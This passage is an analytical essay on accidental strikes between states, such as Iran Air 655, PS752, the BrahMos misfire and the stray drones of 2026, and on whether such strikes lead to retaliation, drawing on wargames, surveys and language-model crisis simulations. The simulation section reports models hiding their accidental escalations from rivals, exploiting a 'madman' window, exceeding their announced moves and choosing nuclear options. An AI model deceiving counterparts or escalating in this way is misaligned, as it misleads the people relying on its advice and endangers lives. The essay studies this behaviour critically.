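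Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. By the time it was within 10 miles, he had less than a minute to decide. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that the Vincennes crew had better information than he did.

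Senior officers disagreed about whether correct data would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably would not have. He reasoned that an attacker could send a civilian code and fly in an air corridor, so even without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, who led Centcom, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more likely to be right, because Rogers had already held fire once when one piece of evidence was missing. Crist also said he would correct the standing guidance that labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

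Iran soon knew that it had lost a civilian aircraft. According to a document from the International Court of Justice, Iranian gunboats broke off the fight to look for survivors, and Iran sent messages to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that day and the next. The Pentagon first said the ship had shot down an F-14 but retracted this within hours, according to AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals*. Crowe admitted the mistake on television the same day, an American diplomat recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

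Parts of Crowe's first account were wrong or incomplete. He said the Vincennes had been in international waters, but it had entered Iranian waters. He also said the airliner had ignored seven warnings. UPI (1988) reported that ICAO's investigators confirmed American ships had sent warnings, but that the airliner may not have been monitoring the frequency used for four of them. Only one warning clearly identified Flight 655, and it came about 40 seconds before the missiles hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*.

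The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. In August the Pentagon acknowledged that the ship's crew had misread their data, but it cleared them and put most of the blame on Iran. President Reagan sent Iran a note expressing deep regret but did not formally apologize. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

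Iran did not openly retaliate. Two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think its leaders saw the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war. Some people suspect that Iran took revenge covertly by commissioning the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie that December, which would make the most famous example of restraint a case of delayed retaliation. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of that attack, and nobody has proved that Iran was involved.

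### Ukraine International Airlines 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air-defence crews were expecting a counter-attack. A few hours later, one of them shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

The crew's radar was misaligned by 107 degrees, Binnie (2020) reported in Janes, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction. An operator had moved the launcher and forgotten to reset north. The crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and fired twice, 30 seconds apart, according to The EurAsian Times. They fired without authorisation, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

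On 11 January 2020, Iran admitted that it had shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 three days earlier. Canada, which had lost many citizens, had already learned of the missile from its own intelligence services and announced it, according to the prime minister's message in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed an operator's error. Canada replied that the report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions", according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Canada, Ukraine, Sweden and Britain later took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

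This case provides little evidence about retaliation between rivals. Iran feared an American attack, but its missiles killed Iranians, Canadians, Ukrainians and others, so the United States had no losses of its own to retaliate for.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 125 kilometres into Pakistan and hit the wall of a house, injuring nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an unnamed Pakistani official described the BrahMos as nuclear-capable, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

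AP reported that Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from launch, including for more than three minutes in Pakistani airspace. At a press conference the next evening, a military spokesman said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and left it to India to explain, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement*. India had said nothing for more than 24 hours. The two armed forces have a hotline for such emergencies, but several media reports claimed that India never used it, according to South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia*.

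India admitted on 11 March that it had launched the missile, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that the Indian air force dismissed three officers in August after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. The dismissals suggest that the first explanation was incomplete. India also refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. In September, Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, told a workshop that "the launch was no accident", according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*.

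Pakistan protested but did not strike back, although South Asian Voices mentions reports that it had considered doing so. Relations were fairly calm at the time, and the single missile, which hit a garden wall, did not look like the start of a war.

### The missile that fell in Poland

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about a hundred missiles at Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. In early press reports, an American intelligence official said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. The Polish government called the missile Russian-made, summoned the Russian ambassador and put some military units on higher alert. It also considered asking for formal consultations with its NATO allies.

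A few hours later President Biden said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile fired at incoming Russian missiles. The description "Russian-made" had not identified who fired it, because both sides used the same Soviet-designed weapons. President Zelensky first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then said he could not be certain. Ukraine does not seem to have formally accepted responsibility since.

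Poland did not retaliate. If NATO had struck back within the first hour, it would have attacked Russia for a missile that Ukraine had fired.

### The Azerbaijani airliner

Russian air defences near Grozny were firing at Ukrainian drones on 25 December 2024 when an Azerbaijan Airlines flight approached the city. Fragments from a missile damaged the airliner. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

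Azerbaijan said straight away that something outside the aircraft had caused the damage. Its officials pointed to holes in the fuselage and jamming of satellite navigation over Russia. President Ilham Aliyev demanded that Russia admit responsibility, punish those involved and pay compensation, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. Three days after the crash, President Putin apologised that it had happened in Russian airspace but did not say that Russia had caused it.

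Relations between Azerbaijan and Russia deteriorated sharply, and in July 2025 Aliyev threatened to go to an international court. In October, more than nine months after the crash, Putin acknowledged Russia's part in it and said that two missiles aimed at drones had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft because of a technical malfunction. In April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. Their statement, reprinted in Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026), refers to the "unintended operation of an air defense system in the airspace of the Russian Federation". It does not specify whose system it was or mention punishment. Experts quoted by JAMnews thought the outcome reflected the balance of power between the two countries.

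### Stray drones in 2026

Ukraine now sends large numbers of long-range attack drones at Russia's Baltic ports, and some have ended up in the NATO members Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Estonia's defence minister said that by 2 December 2026, Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times, on 12 days, and six had fallen on its territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026).

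These drones need no pilot. They typically follow a route programmed before launch and rely largely on satellite signals for navigation. Russian transmitters can drown out those signals (jamming) or send false ones (spoofing). A spoofed drone miscalculates its position, and its autopilot steers it towards the wrong place. Small errors also grow over long distances. A drone that flies three degrees off course for 1,000 kilometres ends up about 52 kilometres from its target. In March one of these drones hit the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a port that Ukraine was attacking that night, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026).

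Ukrainian officials say that Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO countries on purpose. Russia could instead be jamming them only to protect its ports, and Estonia's defence minister does not rule out mistakes in programming the routes. Nothing in the drone debris found in Estonia suggests that Ukraine planned to fly through Estonian airspace.

The Baltic governments could often see the drones coming. On 19 May, a Romanian jet on a NATO mission shot one down 14 minutes after it entered Estonia. The Estonian military was already tracking it when it crossed the border, and Ukraine apologised the same day, according to *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (Global News, 2026). On 1 September, a drone heading for the city of Narva turned back before the border, and another crossed into Estonia half an hour later. NATO jets were in the air but did not fire, according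 to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026).

The political effects were larger than the physical ones. After stray drones reached Latvia in May, the defence minister resigned, and the government fell within days. The Baltic governments support Ukraine's war effort, and none of them treated the drones as a Ukrainian attack. The greater danger came from Russia, because an accident between friendly states can give a hostile third country a pretext. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed without evidence that Ukraine was launching drones from Latvia, and said it knew the location of Latvian "decision-making centers", according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

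Outsiders still do not know whether a drone strike on Azerbaijan in the first week of the war on Iran was an error. On 5 March drones hit the airport terminal in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran, and landed near a school, injuring four people. Azerbaijan accused Iran, and President Aliyev called it a terrorist act and ordered the army to prepare retaliation, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran denies role in drone attack on Azerbaijan’s Nakhchivan* (2026). Iran denied any involvement. Three days later its president telephoned Aliyev and promised an investigation, and the day after that cargo traffic between the two countries resumed, according to OC Media's *Pezeshkian calls Aliyev, denies involvement in drone strike on Azerbaijan*. Iran's foreign minister later said that the call, which included a greeting and proverbs in Azerbaijani, had completely changed the situation.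 He had an interest in praising his own president's diplomacy, but the timing supports his claim.

### Why the victims held back

| Case | Crisis or calm | Deaths | First admission | Channels | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crisis between the two states | 290 | Same day | No diplomatic relations; complaints through international bodies | Court case, settlement after eight years |
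| Flight 752, 2020 | Crisis, but with the United States | 176 | 3 days | Ukraine had an embassy in Tehran; Canada did not | Protests, court case |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Calm | 0 | 2 days | Hotline, reportedly unused | Protest, three officers dismissed |
| Poland, 2022 | War next door | 2 | No formal admission | Close contact with Ukraine and NATO | Higher alert, no retaliation |
| Azerbaijani airliner, 2024 | Drone attack on Russia; calm between the two states | 38 | Over 9 months | Presidents in contact | Diplomatic rift, compensation |
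| Baltic drones, 2026 | War next door | None reported | Sometimes the same day | Close contact with Ukraine | Protests, fall of Latvia's government |
| Nakhchivan, 2026 (cause disputed) | Crisis | 0 | Denied | Presidents' call after 3 days | Trade resumed |

Prompt admissions do not explain the restraint shown in the table. The United States admitted its mistake within a day and Russia took more than nine months, yet neither victim went to war. Slow admissions did damage relations, most clearly between Russia and Azerbaijan. Working communication channels do not explain the restraint either. India reportedly did not use its hotline, and the United States and Iran had no embassies in each other's capitals.

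The victims' own information may have mattered more than anything the firing state said, because a government with good sensors can recognise an accident without trusting its rival. Pakistan had tracked the BrahMos and knew that a single missile had hit nothing of military value. Allied tracking data helped to correct the first reports about the missile in Poland.

Power and friendship also help explain why the victims did not go to war. Iran was exhausted after eight years of war and could not have won a war against the United States, and Azerbaijan is far weaker than Russia. Poland and the Baltic states did not want to fight a country they were arming. In most of these cases, the victim had strong reasons to avoid war whatever had caused the attack. With so few cases and so many plausible explanations, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

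### Alerts that make errors more likely

The BrahMos launch happened during routine maintenance. The other known accidents all happened during fighting or while a crew was expecting an attack. The officers on the Vincennes had read intelligence warnings about an Iranian assault over the Fourth of July weekend and knew that Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The Iranian crew in 2020 was expecting American missiles. The Russian crew near Grozny was facing real drones.

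A state's response to an accidental attack can also make another accident more likely, even if the state doesn't retaliate. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 American sailors. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq, but it revised its rules for opening fire and stressed to its captains that they need not wait to be shot at. Rogers was operating under those rules when he fired at the airliner 14 months later.

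The conflict between India and Pakistan shows how much it matters whether two states are already fighting when an accident happens. In February 2019, Indian jets bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan retaliated with its own aircraft. During the air battle, an Indian air-defence crew shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six people on board and a civilian on the ground. If a BrahMos missile had strayed into Pakistan that day, it would have arrived while the two countries were already trading air strikes. In May 2025 they fought for four days and India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, so Pakistan would have had no reason to think that one of them was a mistake.

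Crises make accidents more likely and also make states more likely to retaliate for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that retaliation follows 1 per cent of accidents in calm times and 20 per cent of accidents between rivals in a crisis. If 90 accidents happen in calm times and ten in crises, the 90 should lead to about one retaliation and the ten to about two. Someone who studied only a dozen calm cases would probably see no retaliation and conclude that accidents are harmless.

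### How much the peaceful record proves

None of the six known accidents in the table led to war. This record is compatible with a risk of war as high as 39 per cent per accident, by the method used earlier for faultless weapons trials. Only two of the six, Iran Air 655 and the BrahMos, hit a rival of the firing state, and two peaceful outcomes are compatible with a risk of up to 78 per cent. The true risk is surely much lower, given how costly war is for both sides, but this judgement is based on general knowledge of how governments behave rather than on these cases.

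These cases are also not a representative sample, because they are famous as accidents partly because they ended peacefully. When an error leads to war, each government has reason to insist that the other side attacked on purpose, and historians later look for deeper causes. But many small errors never reach the newspapers because nobody retaliated, and counting them would make accidents look less likely to lead to war.

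Perhaps the greatest difference between these cases and the ones people fear is how much time leaders had to respond. Pakistan had two days to think, and Poland had several hours before it said publicly whose missile had hit it. Leaders would have had about six minutes to decide while the BrahMos was in the air, according to Deccan Herald's *A broken arrow raises serious questions*. Pakistan did not have to decide in that time, because one incoming missile could not destroy its ability to respond later. The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* argues that fast missiles which might carry either conventional or nuclear warheads are leaving leaders too little time to deliberate carefully. Automated responses could reduce that time further.

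Most of these incidents also involved only one or two missiles. A government can wait to see whether more follow, and if none do within an hour, an accident becomes a more believable explanation. The kind of shared software flaw described earlier would fire a whole fleet's weapons together, so the government would not have this evidence of an accident.

### Historians on accidental war

Many historians doubt that accidental wars exist. Michael Howard wrote in *The Causes of Wars* (1983) that he had yet to find one. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments go to war when they expect to gain more by fighting than by staying at peace, even if they misjudge how long and bloody the war will be. A false alarm is most likely to lead to war by making one side fear an imminent attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found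 only three wars since 1816 that began because of such a fear.

An older incident supports this view. In October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, killing two fishermen. Its nervous crews had mistaken the boats for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain readied its fleet and its newspapers called for war, but both governments agreed to an international inquiry and Russia paid compensation.

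The economist Thomas Schelling accepted that wars start with decisions, but replied that accidents can trigger those decisions. In a crisis, each side may fear that the other is about to strike, and an ambiguous event can make waiting seem more dangerous than attacking. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, searched American military archives for such events and described many in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the alarm was wrongly wired, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

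None of the incidents Sagan found led to a war, which sceptics can take as evidence that the safeguards worked. Sagan replies that some of the safeguards worked by luck, and that a few decades without a nuclear war are too short to prove that the risk is very low. His reply is statistically sound, but it does not show that a fighter taking off by mistake in Wisconsin would have led anyone to start a war, since several more people would have had to make mistakes first.

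The nearest thing to a counterexample is the bombing of the Hungarian town of Kassa, now Košice in Slovakia, by unidentified aircraft on 26 June 1941. Hungary's government blamed the Soviet Union and went to war with it the next day. Historians still disagree about whose aircraft they were, and one theory is that Soviet pilots mistook the town for a target in Slovakia, which was already fighting on Germany's side. If so, Hungary went to war after an accidental attack. Howard's supporters would answer that Hungary's leaders were already inclined to join the German invasion and used the bombing as a pretext. They are probably right, but because somebody always decides to declare war, this argument makes it almost impossible to refute the claim that accidents do not start wars.

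A false alarm can also lead a state to retaliate when no attack has happened. On the night of 4 August 1964, two days after a real clash with North Vietnamese torpedo boats, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that they were under attack again. Their radar and sonar contacts were almost certainly false. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam within a day, and Congress authorised the use of force the same week. President Johnson's government had been considering such strikes for months, so the mistake was not the only cause. The episode is still evidence against the idea that officials will use extra time to discover an error, because the commander on the scene had cabled his doubts to Washington hours before the bombers took off. He later said, however, that the first reports had been genuine.

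## Wargames, surveys and simulations of retaliation

As far as the public record shows, no government has had to decide whether to retaliate for a mistake by a rival's AI-guided weapon. Researchers therefore study hypothetical crises, using wargames played by officials, surveys of the public, and simulations in which language models play the leaders of rival states.

### From an accidental shot to a reply

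An accidental strike leads to retaliation only if the victim notices it, works out who fired, judges whether it was deliberate and decides to hit back. The state that fired must then choose its reply, perhaps before it knows that its own weapon started the exchange. Autonomy could make escalation more or less likely at each of these steps.

| Step | How autonomy could raise the risk | How autonomy could lower it |
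| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Warning software raises a false alarm when nobody has fired. | Better sensors show sooner that only one missile is coming. |
| Attribution | An uncrewed craft has no crew to question, and several armies may own the same model. | The craft's memory may show who launched it. |
| Judging intent | A shared software fault launches many weapons at once, which looks like an attack. | The state that fired can produce a log of the error. |
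| Deciding | Faster weapons leave leaders less time. | Leaders face less pressure to avenge a drone than a crew. |
| The other side's reply | Weapons on automatic return fire before leaders can talk. | Commanders can program weapons to wait for approval. |

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the danger of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide. This depends on the false-alarm rate, because extra time is little help if leaders spend it preparing to respond to an attack that isn't happening.

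### What a single missile reveals about intent

Suppose a missile hits a naval base and nothing follows. The victim can update its suspicion with Bayes' rule:

new odds that the attack was deliberate = old odds × (chance of this evidence if deliberate ÷ chance of this evidence if accidental)

If a lone missile with no follow-up is five times as likely after an accidental launch as after a deliberate one, a government that was 10 per cent sure of a deliberate attack would become about 2 per cent sure (odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45). A government that was 80 per cent sure, because the two states were already in a crisis, would still be about 44 per cent sure (odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 5).

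The next table adds two variations. For the last row, we assume that 20 missiles arriving together are five times as likely if the attack was deliberate as if it was accidental. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

| What the victim sees | Began 10% sure | Began 80% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One missile, then nothing | 2% | 44% |
| One missile, with no time to see whether more follow | 10% | 80% |
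| Twenty missiles at once | 36% | 95% |

The two governments in the first row have the same evidence and reason correctly from it, yet one can relax while the other still faces a 44 per cent chance that it is under attack. If its leaders think they could lose their air force by waiting, that may be enough to make them strike. The result also depends heavily on the factor of five. A rival might deliberately fire a single missile as a warning, and if a lone missile were only twice as likely in an accident as in an attack, the government in the crisis would put the chance of attack at 67 per cent.

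In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

### Flash war

*Flash Wars*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), takes its central idea from finance. In a "flash crash", trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. In a flash war, opposing weapons would react to each other in the same way, faster than people could intervene. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) describes a related idea from Chinese military academics, a "battlefield singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

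The risk of a flash war depends on how many shots each side fires in reply, not only on how fast it fires them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each side's weapons fire an average of 1.5 shots for every shot they detect, and each reply takes two seconds. One accidental shot then grows to about 58 shots in the tenth reply, 20 seconds later. If the weapons reply at the same speed but fire an average of 0.8 shots for each one detected, the exchange will probably have ended by then. A commander could therefore reduce the danger without slowing the weapons, by restricting what they may fire at and how often.

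This is somewhat reassuring about the automatic weapons that navies already use. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile gives the other side nothing new to shoot at. The loop needs weapons on both sides that are allowed to attack whatever fired at them, such as a launcher, a radar or another ship. It would also be harder to stop than a flash crash. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but each army can only limit its own weapons, and may fear that the other has not done the same.

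### Wargames with human players

The best-known wargame on this subject comes from the American research organisation RAND. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues report in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players had set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because a commander who switches weapons to automatic to look determined also removes the person who could have stopped a mistake.

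RAND describes the report as exploratory. One game can show how escalation could happen, but showing that autonomy makes it more likely would take many games, some with autonomous forces and some without. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players retaliated less severely when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. An accident that destroys only uncrewed machines may therefore be easier to contain. This would not apply if a stray autonomous weapon killed a ship's crew, because the victims would be people.

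Little research has since tested Wong and colleagues' finding about speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that earlier claims about AI and escalation, including flash wars, rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. In 2023, CSIS researchers ran a more controlled experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had integrated AI into its forces and decision-making. Everything else was the same for both groups, including the rival's scripted moves.

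The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, the rival attacked the ally's bases, killing four of the players' military advisers. In the third, it struck targets across both countries, including early-warning radars. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their first responses, in which parts of the rival's forces they wanted to hit, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. But in the last round, players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose stronger conventional strikes, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

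The experiment is too small to support CSIS's argument that the lack of difference elsewhere is evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With about 15 players in a group, only a very large difference was likely to show up. The one positive result is also uncertain, because the researchers made at least six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95⁶).

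The scripted rival is a bigger limitation for studying accidents. Its attacks were deliberate and its weapons could not react to the players' moves, so the game could not have produced a flash war. RAND's result is therefore compatible with CSIS's, because RAND's players saw what fast systems can do, while CSIS tested how people act when they know more or less about a rival's software.

RAND has published an exercise about attribution, set in a "robot insurgency". In its scenario, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies, which makes it hard to know whom to hold responsible.

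### Whether people forgive a machine

If the public in the victim country forgave a machine's error more readily than a person's, the country's leaders would find it easier to show restraint. Survey researchers have studied related questions, but not quite this one. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a large experiment on Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people thought they were compared with weapons that humans operate. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative American sample. They varied how autonomous a system was and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians.

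These questions concern weapons used by the respondent's own side. An American who excuses an American drone operator might not excuse a foreign government whose drone killed Americans. The samples are also narrow. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a survey experiment in several countries, notes that earlier experiments recruited almost entirely in the United States and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval.

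Experiments on car crashes measure blame more directly. When a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, and only one of them had erred, people blamed whichever had erred. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less than the person. If this carries over to weapons, and an officer approved a strike on a ship that software had mislabelled, most of the anger would be directed at the officer, and so perhaps at the officer's government. But a car crash involves no enemy, and anger at a driver is very different from support for an air strike.

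Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people respond differently to a mistaken missile launch when software is responsible rather than an officer. Researchers could tell participants that a rival's missile has killed 30 of their country's sailors, tell a random half that software launched it by mistake and the other half that an officer launched it by mistake, and ask both groups how their government should respond. They could then repeat the experiment with officials, who would make the decision in a real crisis.

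### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play hundreds of crises in an afternoon, which no group of officials could do. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one model play all the countries in each game. The models, which are now several generations old, included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, according to Discover. The simulated crisis lasted 14 days, and the models chose from 27 options ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

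*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises in which moves could escalate by accident. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both models announced a move and then secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear threat or anything more severe, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising that move by one to three steps. The program told only the model whose move had changed, so its rival saw the harsher move without being told it was an accident.

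Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival that a move was accidental, although the program had prompted the models to consider doing so. All-out nuclear war was a model's move three times, twice by accident. In both accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme option short of all-out war, and the program raised it to all-out war.

The rules encouraged this silence. A model gained territory by escalating further than its rival, so it could benefit from looking reckless. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that it now had a "madman" window. A real government would have more reason to explain itself, because it would also have to think about its allies, its voters and its own survival.

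Payne also concludes that models misread their rivals' accidents as deliberate aggression, and calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. Payne supports this with two quotations and doesn't count how often it happened. The models' suspicion was also fairly reasonable, because the only sign of an accident was that a rival's action went beyond what it had announced. Claude went beyond its announcements in 60 to 70 per cent of its middle- and high-level moves. Accidents can account for only a minority of those, so a rival that assumed deception would usually have been right.

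Payne's most quoted figure is that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The figure seems to include every option from a single tactical strike upwards, two of which are only threats, so it may overstate how often models used the weapons. The models were still aggressive, and none of them ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with an old border dispute and let them write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, both at first and after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out when League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

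League and Dawson suspect that much of the aggression in earlier studies comes from the goals and rules of the game. Payne's scenarios support this to some extent, because the leaders in them were told that backing down would bring disaster, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a game had a deadline. But League and Dawson admit that they ran each version only a few times and changed more than one thing compared with Payne. Running one model a few hundred times, with the goals and the menu of actions varied separately, could probably settle the question.

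Comparisons between AI and people also disagree about which is more aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. In a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team kept escalating while the AI played defensively. That was a single exercise, so the difference could come from the scenario, the model or the particular people who took part.

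Running more games would not solve all of these problems. A thousand games with one model measure that model's behavior very precisely, but League and Dawson warn that such games cannot show whether any other player would behave similarly. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before.

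Even a perfect simulation of this kind would be weak evidence of how a fielded weapon behaves. A missile-defence program compares a radar track with stored criteria, and a drone's classifier scores shapes in a picture. Neither weighs national prestige or chooses among options ranging from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. The games are more relevant to language models that advise officers and ministers, for which the gap between Payne's results and League and Dawson's is itself informative. A model whose recommendation changes from compromise to nuclear strikes when someone rewords its goal needs careful testing before anyone relies on it.

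### Would anyone believe that the machine did it?

A government that hits a rival by accident can blame a malfunction, but so can a government that attacked on purpose. The victim that saw a lone missile was 44 per cent sure the attack was deliberate. If every government with a real accident would blame the machine, and nine in ten deliberate attackers would do the same, hearing the excuse should lower that figure only to about 42 per cent.

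Evidence that a deliberate attacker would be very reluctant to give is much more convincing. Suppose half of the governments with a real accident would ground every weapon of that type and open the logs to inspectors, while only one deliberate attacker in 20 would. A victim that saw a government do both would lower its estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate from 44 to about 7 per cent. (These figures are again assumptions.) But grounding a fleet in a crisis weakens a country's defences, and a rival may learn from the logs how to fool the weapon. Governments can also forge logs. To guard against accusations of forgery, an army could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each log as the weapon records it, so that any later change could be detected.

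India blamed a malfunction for its stray missile and later dismissed three officers over it. When a government blames a machine for something people did wrong, later claims of malfunction become harder to believe.

Autonomy might make it more plausible to claim that a launch was accidental, since such weapons are known to be able to act without an order. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because leaders have less control over it. If people accept that a machine might carry out a threat against its leaders' wishes, they may also accept that it could fire by mistake. But if the excuse works, governments that don't deserve to be excused will use it too. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes a "moral hazard" in autonomous weapons, meaning that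 decision-makers take bigger risks when they do not bear the consequences. A victim who understands this may hold the rival government responsible even while believing that the launch was an accident.

### Hotlines, incident agreements and human control

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, but in the quoted passages neither government says whether "incidents" includes weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the channel with Cold War confidence-building measures and notes that it has no enforcement or verification.

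A hotline helps only if both sides use it. India reportedly left its hotline to Pakistan unused in 2022, and after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline is also too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, though it could still prevent another if a government used it to offer proof quickly.

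Incident agreements set rules before anything goes wrong. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, with regular meetings between the two navies to review complaints. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the 1972 agreement "a quiet success" in 1985. Dangerous encounters did become rarer, though relations were also improving when the two sides signed it. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Its rules would have to be in the software, because it would cover craft with no captain to read a signal or exercise good seamanship.

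Such an agreement could require autonomous craft to identify themselves. Ships already show two red lights when they cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, and a drone boat could use a light or radio signal to show that nobody is steering it. A nearby captain might then read a sudden turn as a fault instead of a threat. No public trial seems to have tested whether this works. In a crisis, a state could also abuse the signal by putting it on a boat that a person was steering and blaming the software afterwards.

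CSIS's experiment weakly supports exchanging information about military AI. Players who knew what their rival's systems could do chose milder strikes in the last round, and CSIS recommends talks on how each side uses algorithms in a crisis. Governments will be reluctant to reveal much, since the same information would help a rival attack those systems.

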